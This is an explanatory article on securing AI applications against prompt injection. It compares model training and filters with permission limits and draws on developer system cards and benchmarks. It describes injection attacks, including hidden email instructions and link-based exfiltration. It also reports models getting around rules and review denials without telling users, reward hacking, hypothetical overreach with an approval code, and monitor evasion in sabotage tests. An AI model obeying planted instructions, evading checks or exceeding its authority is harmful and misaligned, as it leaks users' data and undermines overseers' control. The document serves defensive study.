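# Protecting the model or protecting the data: two approaches to securing AI applications, and where each fails

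## What an AI application can reach and where protection can sit

An AI application is software that uses a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, for part of its work. The first widely used ones were chatbots. Newer ones search a company's files, read its mail and send messages on a person's behalf, so a failure can now leak a document as well as produce a bad answer. Developers guard against such failures in two broad ways. Model-level protection uses training, instructions and filters to make the model less likely to produce or do something harmful. Data-level protection uses the software around the model to limit what data the application can read and where that data can go.

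Few developers choose only one approach. Microsoft's security guidance for AI applications on its Azure cloud lists content filters and safety instructions alongside tight permissions for the model's tools, labels on sensitive data and human approval. The dispute is over which approach to rely on more. People who put the data first argue that even a well-aligned, well-guarded model is a risk once it has unrestricted access to sensitive data. Those who put the model first answer that this access makes the tool useful, and that many harms involve no sensitive data. People who put the data first also disagree about whether to restrict what the model reads or to let it read widely and control where the data flows afterwards.

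### One request to an office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read an employee's mail and the company's shared files, and can send email. An employee asks it to summarise what a supplier has written about the new contract, compare that with the company's draft, and email the result to the employee's manager.

The application joins this request to the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. It then searches the mailbox and the shared files and copies out whatever matches, a step called retrieval. Microsoft states that its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches only the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user already has permission to open. The instructions, the request and the retrieved text together form the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output.

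The model uses that context to produce a tool call, a request that other software act for it. Here the call contains the recipient and text of an email. Ordinary software sends the email and adds the outcome to the context. The model then continues, perhaps with another search, until it has a reply for the employee. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in six steps, two of them optional. An application in which the model chooses its own tool calls is called an agent.

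A developer can place a control at every point on the path.

| Point on the path | Controls that can sit there | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's prompt | A filter that blocks abusive or malicious requests | Model |
| Retrieval | A permission check on each message and file; a rule that keeps some folders out of the search | Data |
| Assembly of the context | Markers around text from outside; a detector that scans it for planted instructions | Model |
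| The model's own output | Training and a system prompt that favour refusal | Model |
| The tool call | A list of allowed tools and recipients; a pause for the employee's approval | Data, if fixed rules enforce it |
| Execution of the call | Narrow credentials; a sandbox, meaning a closed-off environment with limited network access | Data |
| The result that returns to the context | A detector, as at assembly | Model |
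| The reply on the screen | A filter for harmful or confidential text | Model |
| Links and images in the reply | A rule that strips out those pointing outside the company | Data |

Real products use several of these at once. After the model answers, and before the user sees anything, Copilot runs what Microsoft describes as responsible AI checks and security, compliance and privacy reviews.

The assistant's reach is the data it can read and the actions it can take with its permissions. In this example, it can read the whole mailbox and every shared file the employee's account can open, and it can send email to any address. The request needed only perhaps a dozen messages, one draft and one recipient.

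### Indirect prompt injection

Now suppose that a stranger sends the employee an email that mentions the contract. The email also contains a line, in white text on a white background, that tells the assistant to find the latest board papers and send them to an outside address. The search picks up the email because it matches the request. The hidden line enters the context with everything else, and the model may follow it as if the employee had typed it. Planting instructions in content for a model to read and follow is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs only an email address, not an account or access to the assistant.

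*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious message contained a hidden prompt, which took control of Copilot when the user asked for a summary of the message. The prompt instructed Copilot to find sensitive information, encode it in invisible characters, and put it in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data left the application. Removing Copilot's ability to send email would not have stopped this attack, because the link was the exit channel. An exit channel is any route by which data can leave an application, and there are usually more of them than the obvious one.

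An injection can enter the context without the attack succeeding. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the two events and points out that a detector trained to separate clean inputs from injected ones may detect attack wording without showing whether the attack controls the response. A detector's score therefore does not by itself measure how often attacks succeed.

### Instructions and data in one stream

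Attackers have used this kind of trick on databases before. If a website pastes what a visitor types into a form directly into a database command written in the query language SQL, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The developer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats the text only as a value, whatever it contains.

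Language models have no equivalent of the blank. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database treats instructions and data as different things, while a model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from the tokens so far. The system prompt, the employee's request, the stranger's email and the contract draft all become one sequence, and the same layers of the network process all of it. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are text too. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), which examines the templates that applications use to mix trusted and untrusted text, calls the boundary "purely textual", so the model has to infer which passages carry authority. In October 2026, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* still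 described models as lacking a hard architectural boundary between instructions and data.

David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. Training a model to favour its real instructions, or marking outside text as data, can make attacks harder. But he says these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

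Even a better architecture would leave another difficulty, because sometimes the user wants the model to act on instructions it finds in data. If the employee writes "do what Priya asks in her last email", Priya's email is the instruction. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and report that many defences look effective because they suppress this sort of input, which existing tests rarely require. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a hijacking from a welcome change of plan by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. A model has trouble determining either from the text alone.

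An attacker does not always need to give an instruction. If the stranger's email only misstates a price, the manager's summary may repeat the error. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this follows from first principles, since any output that uses data must be influenced by it. They expect that cleanly separating instructions from data, if anyone achieved it, would prevent a large share of prompt injections but not all of them.

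### Where the two levels meet

Researchers classify protections differently. Christodorescu and colleagues sort them into model, system and user levels, and Wang and colleagues into text, model and execution levels. Controls on actions and exit channels are hard to place under any scheme, because they can be seen as protecting either the model or the data. For example, someone who trusts models sees a check on outgoing mail as another guardrail (a filter or classifier that inspects what enters or leaves a model), while someone who doesn't trust them sees it as a limit on the movement of data.

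Controls are better classified by how they work than by where they sit. A control on an action or an exit channel counts as data-level when fixed rules outside the model enforce it, such as a rule that the assistant may send mail only to company addresses. A second model that estimates whether each outgoing message looks like a leak does not count, even though it runs as a separate program, because an attacker can try to word the message so that the estimate is wrong.

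Some designs combine enforcement by code with judgment by a person or a model. Software can force a pause for the employee's approval every time, but the value of the pause depends on whether the employee reads what they approve. In Progent, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, code checks every tool call against a policy that either a person or a language model can write. If a model writes the policy, code still enforces it consistently, but the rules themselves can vary with the model's output.

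"Data-centric" has two unrelated meanings. Data-centric security, an older term from corporate computing, means protecting the data itself rather than only the networks and servers that hold it. Data-centric AI means improving the quality of a model's training data. People who favor protecting the data in the present dispute follow the security tradition and have no particular view on training data.

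### Three older ideas

That tradition is about fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also preferred systems that deny access unless someone has granted it, because people soon complain when they are wrongly refused, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets people through and may go unnoticed. They also described controls that stay attached to information after its release. This was an early form of information-flow control, in which fixed rules check the labels on data before it leaves.

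Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions in advance. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to go to issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and comment that the work is done. The agent should be able only to access that page and write in the comment box. Nobody could know these permissions before the user typed the request, and the next request will need different ones. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that, in practice, agents typically have the same access to all their tools whatever the task.

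The reference monitor, an idea from the early 1970s, is a check that every access must pass. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to test completely. A language model is poorly suited to this role because text that it reads can change how it behaves and, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, nobody can prove it will always enforce a policy. Protecting the data therefore calls for a check in ordinary code, which needs a definite condition to test. A few lines of code can check whether a recipient is inside the company, but not whether an email contains only what the manager needs, which is often the question that matters.

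The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates code for the machine to run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler used its own right on the user's behalf because it "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. Hardy's remedy was to give a program each permission together with the file it applies to, so that the compiler could write a user's output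 only with authority the user had supplied.

The office assistant is in the compiler's position. It has the employee's authority and takes in text from anyone who can write to the employee. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because Hardy's remedy requires the program to identify which party it is acting for, and a model that receives everything in one stream of text cannot do this reliably. He cites a rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Followed strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from finishing the original request, because after reading the supplier's email it would have only a supplier's privileges and could not open the contract draft or write to the manager.

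One way to relax the rule is to split the assistant into two agents. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tests this design with attacks from LLMail-Inject, a challenge that drew 461,640 attempts to make a mail assistant send unauthorised email. A Reader agent with no privileged tools opens the mail and summarises it in a fixed format. An Actor agent, which can send email, sees only that summary. The attacker's words no longer reach the Actor, but they still influence the summary, so the protection depends on how strictly the summary's contents are limited.

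### Four routes to harm

An outsider can hijack the model, as the stranger does with the email. Most research on agent security is about this route, which is the only one of the four that requires an attacker outside the company.

A user can ask for something they should not see. For example, an employee asks what colleagues earn, the search finds a payroll spreadsheet that someone saved in an open folder, and the assistant answers. Defenses against manipulating the model do not help, because no one manipulated it. Restricting the assistant to files the user may open does not help either, because the folder's permissions were wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

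The model can also make a mistake without being attacked. It might send the summary to a customer who has the same first name as the manager, or attach a version of the draft that shows the lowest price the company would accept. A detector for planted instructions would not catch these mistakes because no instructions were planted. Least privilege does apply, and Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from "an accident or error."

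Finally, the model can exceed its instructions. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to get the contract approved by the end of the day, and the manager is away. The assistant finds a deputy's approval code in an old email and sends it to the finance department, which the employee never authorised it to do. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that agents may try to evade a security policy because of their propensity for reward hacking, which means meeting a goal in a way its designers did not intend. Unlike a model that makes an accidental mistake, one that treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task might search for a gap in the permissions.

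## The case for protecting the model

People who favor protecting the model argue that fixed rules miss the context needed to judge a request. Suppose the supplier's email asks the office assistant to send the signed contract to a new address at an outside law firm. A rule that allows mail only to company addresses would block the message even if the request were genuine, and a rule that also allows any address the supplier names would let it through even if a thief had taken over the supplier's mailbox. The right decision depends on what the employee asked for, what the two companies had already agreed and how odd the new address looks. The model has this information in its context, but a rule that checks addresses uses only the address. A model can also respond to cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

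Supporters also argue that protection trained into a model benefits every application that uses it, because training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, makes this point about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes him as saying that a company hosting one itself wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in".

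On this view, cutting off a model's access gives up much of what the tool is for. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes access to browsers, connected apps and files as necessary for real work. It adds that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack, but that this "is not useful robustness". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied its GPT-6 Astra model, describes model alignment as "the primary lever" and monitoring as an additional layer. That passage concerns models that misbehave on their own rather than prompt injection, but it clearly puts alignment first. Still, neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic relies on training alone. Both add filters and checks, most of which are also models.

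### Ranking instructions by source

A model's developer can train it to give more weight to instructions from some sources than from others. OpenAI calls its ranking of sources the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt and the application developer's messages outrank the user's messages, and text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or a web page, has no authority to override any of them.

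In outline, the training works by conflict. The developer builds tasks in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, for instance a system prompt that forbids revealing a password and a user who claims to be an administrator. A grader checks which message the model obeyed, and training reinforces the right choice. The grader has to be good, because a model can also earn the reward by exploiting its mistakes. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reports that it improved the grading of its instruction-hierarchy tasks to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to trick. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests.)

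OpenAI tests the ranking against indirect injections, such as the stranger's email, and direct ones, in which the user tries to get around the system prompt.

The ranking also lets a developer adjust an agent without retraining it. For example, GPT-5.6 receives a high-ranking message containing a confirmation policy that lists the actions that need the user's approval. If a new problem appears, OpenAI can rewrite the policy the same day, and a company that builds on the model can write its own.

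But a learned ranking is a tendency, and a model can reason its way around it. Anthropic describes a case with no attacker involved in the system card for its Claude Opus 5 model (July 2026). A system prompt told a near-final version of the model not to fetch web pages with curl, a command-line program. The model's reasoning first called the prompt "unambiguous", then argued that the rule would be absurd if it covered the page in question. The model used curl and did not tell the user. Anthropic found attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The case still counts against the argument from unforeseen cases, because the flexibility that helps a model handle situations no rule covers also lets it find exceptions to rules that apply.

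### Training against an automated attacker

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and rewards it for resisting them. Anthropic places prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards its Claude models for identifying them and refusing to comply. The method needs a large supply of attacks, but red-teamers, who write them by hand, work slowly.

OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, to increase the supply of them. Its engineers first prepared scenarios, each specifying what text the attacker may control (the body of an email, a banner on a web page, part of a file) and what counts as success. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. It trains alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and also completes its original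 task. Without the second condition, a defender could earn rewards by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red succeeded much more often than people when OpenAI set both against its older GPT-5.1 model, using scenarios copied from a public red-teaming competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its generation. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, the extra training did not make the model less capable or quicker to refuse legitimate requests.

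Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in its launch post for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. OpenAI's result suggests the opposite, though only for one older target. The disagreement matters because a model trained against an automated attacker learns to resist the kinds of attack it is shown, and the attacker can keep finding the same kind. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may be a single attack repeated. If that holds generally, the number of attacks in a training set is a poor guide to how well it protects the model.

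### Filters on what enters and leaves

A classifier is a model trained to sort its input into categories, here "harmless" and "suspicious". Anthropic's classifiers for its browser agent scan all untrusted content that enters the agent's context, looking for commands in hidden text, altered images or deceptive buttons. When they label content suspicious, the system adjusts the agent's behaviour.

Anthropic now also uses probes, which are small detectors trained on the numbers a model produces internally to represent text. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed those numbers. The probe checks each tool result before the model acts on it and flags content that resembles an injected instruction.

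Filters can also check the model's output. OpenAI runs classifiers on the internal activity of GPT-5.6 Sol while it writes, and the classifiers can stop an unsafe answer partway through. They mainly cover sensitive domains such as biology and computer intrusion, so they do little to protect a company's board papers.

A stricter filter catches more attacks but also flags more innocent text. A supplier's "please return the signed copy by Friday" is an instruction in an email from outside, and an assistant that treated it as an attack would be useless. In Anthropic's tests on coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly easier to attack than its predecessor when both had safeguards. Anthropic defended the change in the Opus 4.8 system card (May 2026) as a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms.

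### Checks on what the model proposes to do

Developers can also screen the model's tool calls before they run. Anthropic does this in auto mode, a setting in some of its products, including Claude Cowork, a workplace agent that can operate a browser. Auto mode combines the probes on incoming content with a classifier that estimates whether each proposed tool call is dangerous and blocks those it judges to be. If the stranger's email gets past the probes and the model tries to send the board papers to an unknown address, the classifier may still block the message.

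OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review. Ordinary code confines the agent to a sandbox. When the agent tries to run certain commands outside it, a second model evaluates them. If the model judges a command unsafe, the software blocks it and returns an instruction to the agent not to try anything substantially similar.

When a reviewer denies a request, the agent has to accept the refusal. OpenAI tested this after training GPT-6 Astra, using tasks that began just after Auto-review had denied a request. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempt. When the obstacle was instead an access error or a content restriction in the environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in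 19%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A pause for the user's approval also depends on the model, which has to recognise that the confirmation policy applies. OpenAI measured the policy's effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, look-alike files and complicated permissions. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a disclosure of data, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Training had already removed most of the failures the policy was meant to catch, which supports the case for putting the model first. Training also helped with accidents and overreach, but disclosure of data was harder to prevent. Astra leaked something in 4.3% of the relevant cases without the policy and 4.5% with it.

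All these mechanisms depend on a model's judgement at some point, but only some of them come with the model.

| Mechanism | What makes the judgement | Does it come with the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of instructions | The main model | Yes |
| Adversarial training | The main model | Yes |
| Probe or input classifier | A separate detector | Only if the application's operator runs it |
| Output classifier | A separate detector | Only if the application's operator runs it |
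| Check on tool calls | A second model, sometimes within a boundary set by code | Only if the application's operator runs it |
| Confirmation policy | The main model, then the user | The training does; someone must supply the policy |

VentureBeat points out, in a comparison of four developers' disclosures, that Anthropic's browser safeguards come with its own products. A company that builds an agent on Anthropic's API gets the model without them. This limits the argument that a model's protections go with it wherever it is used.

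### What the developers report

The Claude results below come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and are for runs in which the model reasoned at length before acting. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI, except where the table mentions Anthropic. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's attack success rate as 3.77%, and OpenAI's card for Astra confirms this by listing Sol's defence success rate as 96.23%.

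| Model | Test | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 browser scenarios, 10 attempts each | Off | 31.5% of attempts, 81 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | On | 0.5% of attempts, 5 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | Off | 3.7% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | On (auto mode) | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts each | Off | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
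| Claude Opus 5 | Same | On (probes) | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Off | 0.2% with 1 attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same, reported by Anthropic | Whatever the public version includes | 3.1% with 1 attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | Not specified | About 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Not specified | 3.77% of attempts |
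| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Not specified | 0.21% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | Not specified | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

The best evidence that the training works comes from browser tests of Claude with the safeguards off. Attacks succeeded in nearly a third of attempts against Opus 4.8 in May, and in fewer than one in 25 against Opus 5 in July. The attacks were evidently the same, since both cards report the same unprotected rate for Opus 4.8. However, professional red-teamers developed them against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to later models.

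No attacks succeeded against auto mode in 129 scenarios, but by a standard statistical rule of thumb, they could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. That is still a great improvement on 81 out of 129. Auto mode also stopped every attack on Claude Mythos 5, a larger model against which 29.7% of attempts succeeded without it. In that case, nearly all the protection came from the safeguards rather than the training.

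OpenAI's figures show a wide gap between direct and indirect attacks. One likely reason is that a user's message has a fixed place in the ranking, while an email mixes information the model must use with instructions it must ignore. The 0.05% figure measures Sol's resistance to GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on, though OpenAI held the test scenarios back from training. TechRepublic notes that these rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the chance of a breach in actual use.

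OpenAI also sells cheaper models in the GPT-6 family. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, fails against 2.87% of indirect attacks, according to a secondhand figure in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If that figure is right, a company that chose Sol over Astra to save money would get a model that fails about fourteen times as often on this kind of test.

### Why the figures do not make a ranking

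The table's five failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 0.05% to 27.0% because they use different measures and different attacks. Some are the share of all attempts that succeed, while others are the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds. Sol's 20.0% and 27.0% both come from Gray Swan benchmarks with fifteen attempts, but OpenAI's version also included attacks from a later competition. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because of that same difference, and because Astra was tested with its safeguards on and Opus 5 was not.

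Changing the test can even reverse which model does better. On OpenAI's indirect attacks, the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed less often than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94%. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card they failed more often, at 30.4% and 43.9% within fifteen attempts, against Sol's 20.0%. Similarly, Anthropic's Mythos 5 did better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 2.6% against 5.9%, but far worse in the browser without safeguards, at 29.7% against 0.93%. So it makes little sense to call one model more resistant to injection than another without naming the kind of work and the kind of attack.

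Most of the figures also come from companies that sell models, and each company chose what to measure. VentureBeat compared the disclosures available in spring 2026. Anthropic tested four settings and published its worst results. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connected apps. Google claimed greater resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no number. Meta tested its filters rather than a model. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks, a classifier and a second model that audits the agent's behaviour cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%. A buyer who looked only for the lowest number would have marked Anthropic down, even though it tested hardest.

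Developers also replace their tests as models improve. Anthropic has dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own, because recent models nearly always passed them. The reason is sound, but changing the tests makes it hard to follow progress over several years.

### What outside evaluators found

Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted injection best, with injection succeeding within fifteen attacks 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

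The tracker supports part of the developers' case. An outside evaluator also found low rates for the best models, and the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is too large for the details of one test to explain. Training, together with any safeguards on the hosted models, evidently makes a large difference. Google's lead shows that a developer that publishes few numbers may still have a robust model. But companies that download an open-weight model to keep their data in-house may be getting the least built-in protection, even though that choice makes them depend on it most.

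Gray Swan has ties to companies whose models it tests. It built the benchmark in Anthropic's card with British and American government institutes and several developers, and it supplies Anthropic with an automated attack tool. It also developed twelve of the tracker's new tests with Nvidia. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's own model did poorly, which is some evidence for that claim.

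PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, reports less comforting results. *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and tries to make them leak data or install ransomware. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also claims that its benchmark is the only known one on which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5%. The narrower finding, that no provider's best model resisted every attack, is consistent with Gray Swan's results and the developers' own.

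### When the guard is also a model

The obvious objection to adding a classifier is that it may not help much, because it is also a model that reads the attacker's text, and the attacker can fool it in the same way. Kolter reports that attackers now write long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, and a classifier could make the same mistake.

The usual reply is that an attacker has to beat several different checks with one attack. Suppose the model falls for 4 attacks in 100, and a filter on incoming text and a filter on outgoing actions each miss one attack in ten. If these failures are independent, only 4 attacks in 10,000 get through. Anthropic makes this argument for auto mode. Its probes inspect inputs and its classifier inspects actions, so an email worded to look innocent to a probe still has to produce an action that looks innocent to the classifier.

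The reply holds if the checks fail for different reasons, which should be measured case by case. Probes work from the internal representations of the model they protect, so if the model represents a passage as a genuine instruction, the probe might also classify it as genuine. The benefit of probes varies. With Opus 4.8, they stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in coding tasks, but only a little over a quarter in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. When the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the computer-use tasks, Anthropic found no significant benefit.

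A check on actions is the more valuable partner because it uses different evidence, but it can only stop what it inspects. In the hidden-link attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, the data left through the assistant's reply, so a classifier that looked for dangerous outgoing tool calls might have had nothing to block. The argument for several checks also depends on the attacker being outside the system. An agent trying to evade a check may know much more about it than an outsider would. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors during certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes succeeded.

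Anthropic adds that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target application works and risks detection with each new attempt. This argument is fair for an attack on one chosen company. But Anthropic also points out that a single injection on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, and an attacker who works that way doesn't need many attempts against any one agent.

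The developers say their models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, but they don't claim the models are immune. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). When Opus 5 was released, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder went further, basing its headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* on the 129 scenarios. Anthropic had earlier written that even a 1% success rate for attacks on its browser agent is a meaningful risk.

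## The case for limiting what the model can read

People who favour limiting access argue that model-level controls can only make a leak less likely, while limits on access can make it impossible. Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the data-security company Concentric AI, argues in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (October 2026) that an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. A company cannot fully control how a model behaves, but it owns the documents, systems and credentials that the agent can reach.

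In September 2026 Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advised companies that already run agents that "the model is never the control." Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes their guidance, under which an agent should not be able to fetch a record that the person it acts for cannot open through the company's ordinary software. The company's existing permission system should limit each search, and software should remove anything the person is not allowed to see before it reaches the model's context.

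The guidance covers actions too. Rittenhouse and Johnson want software to refuse every tool call that no policy allows, and call this the most critical pattern for securing agents. They also warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, all three of which the office assistant has.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's response to the US standards agency NIST. AWS argues that a developer can tell a model to respect a boundary, but the model cannot reliably enforce it. AWS therefore recommends a "security box" of fixed rules outside the agent, which determine the tools, operations and data the agent can use.

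Most of these advocates sell products that their argument favours. Concentric AI sells data-security products, and AWS sells a platform for building the box. But they don't propose dropping model-level protection. Shashanka keeps controls on behaviour and output as further layers, and AWS also sells filters. AWS even accepts that specialised agents might one day replace some of the fixed rules.

### Six passages, three permissions

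Suppose the employee asks the office assistant how hard to push the supplier on price. Six passages in the company's files match the question. The employee is allowed to open three of them: the supplier's latest offer, the draft contract, and a page of the purchasing handbook. The other three are a board paper that gives the highest price the company would pay, a legal note on an old dispute, and a finance memo about replacing the supplier next year.

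One option is to give the model all six passages and tell it not to reveal the last three. The model might refuse to quote the board paper but still advise the employee to settle just below the board's limit, which reveals the figure. If the supplier's offer contains a hidden instruction and the model follows it, the attacker can get all six passages.

The developer could add a filter that checks the answer before the employee sees it. This catches a sentence copied from the board paper. But the model has already read the paper, so a hijacked model can translate the figure, spread it over several replies or put it in an email that the filter doesn't inspect.

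The third option is to search only files the employee is allowed to open. The board paper then never enters the context, so no attack can extract it from there, however it is worded.

| Design | Passages in the context | What a hijacked assistant can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model not to reveal three | Six | All six, and anything else in the company-wide search |
| Filter the answer afterwards | Six | The same, if it disguises the text or uses another exit channel |
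| Remove the three before retrieval | Three | Those three, and anything else the employee may open |

The last column includes more than the six passages because a hijacked agent can run new searches. Removing forbidden files therefore protects the board paper but leaves the employee's whole mailbox exposed.

Experiments support the low ranking of the first two designs. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, on contexts that mix information of different sensitivity. With only a written disclosure policy, the model leaked protected information in 46.5% of cases. Having the same model filter its answers in a second pass reduced this to 33.8%, and using a stronger model, GPT-5.1, as the filter reduced it to 10.4%. Training the original model for the task reduced it further, to 6.3%. These results give some support to people who prioritize protecting the model,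 although a 6.3% leak rate is still high for a payroll file.

A filter can also stop a model from copying protected text but fail to keep the facts in that text secret. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. The filter stopped all copying of long passages, yet an attacker who could adjust three successive questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

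Telling a model which tools it may use has the same weakness. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), models given a list of permitted tools in the prompt did not reliably keep to it. When a proxy, a program between the model and its tools, hid the forbidden tools and checked every call, unauthorised calls fell to zero. The experiment used only one prompt template, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap, but the proxy's protection does not depend on the prompt.

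### Checking permissions before the search

To make documents searchable, software usually cuts them into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An index stores the embeddings with a copy of each document's permissions. When the employee asks a question, ordinary software takes their identity from the login session and looks up their groups. The identity must not come from the model, because a hijacked model could supply the chief executive's identity instead. The software then searches only the passages the employee's groups may read, ranks them by how closely they match the question, and copies the best few into the context.

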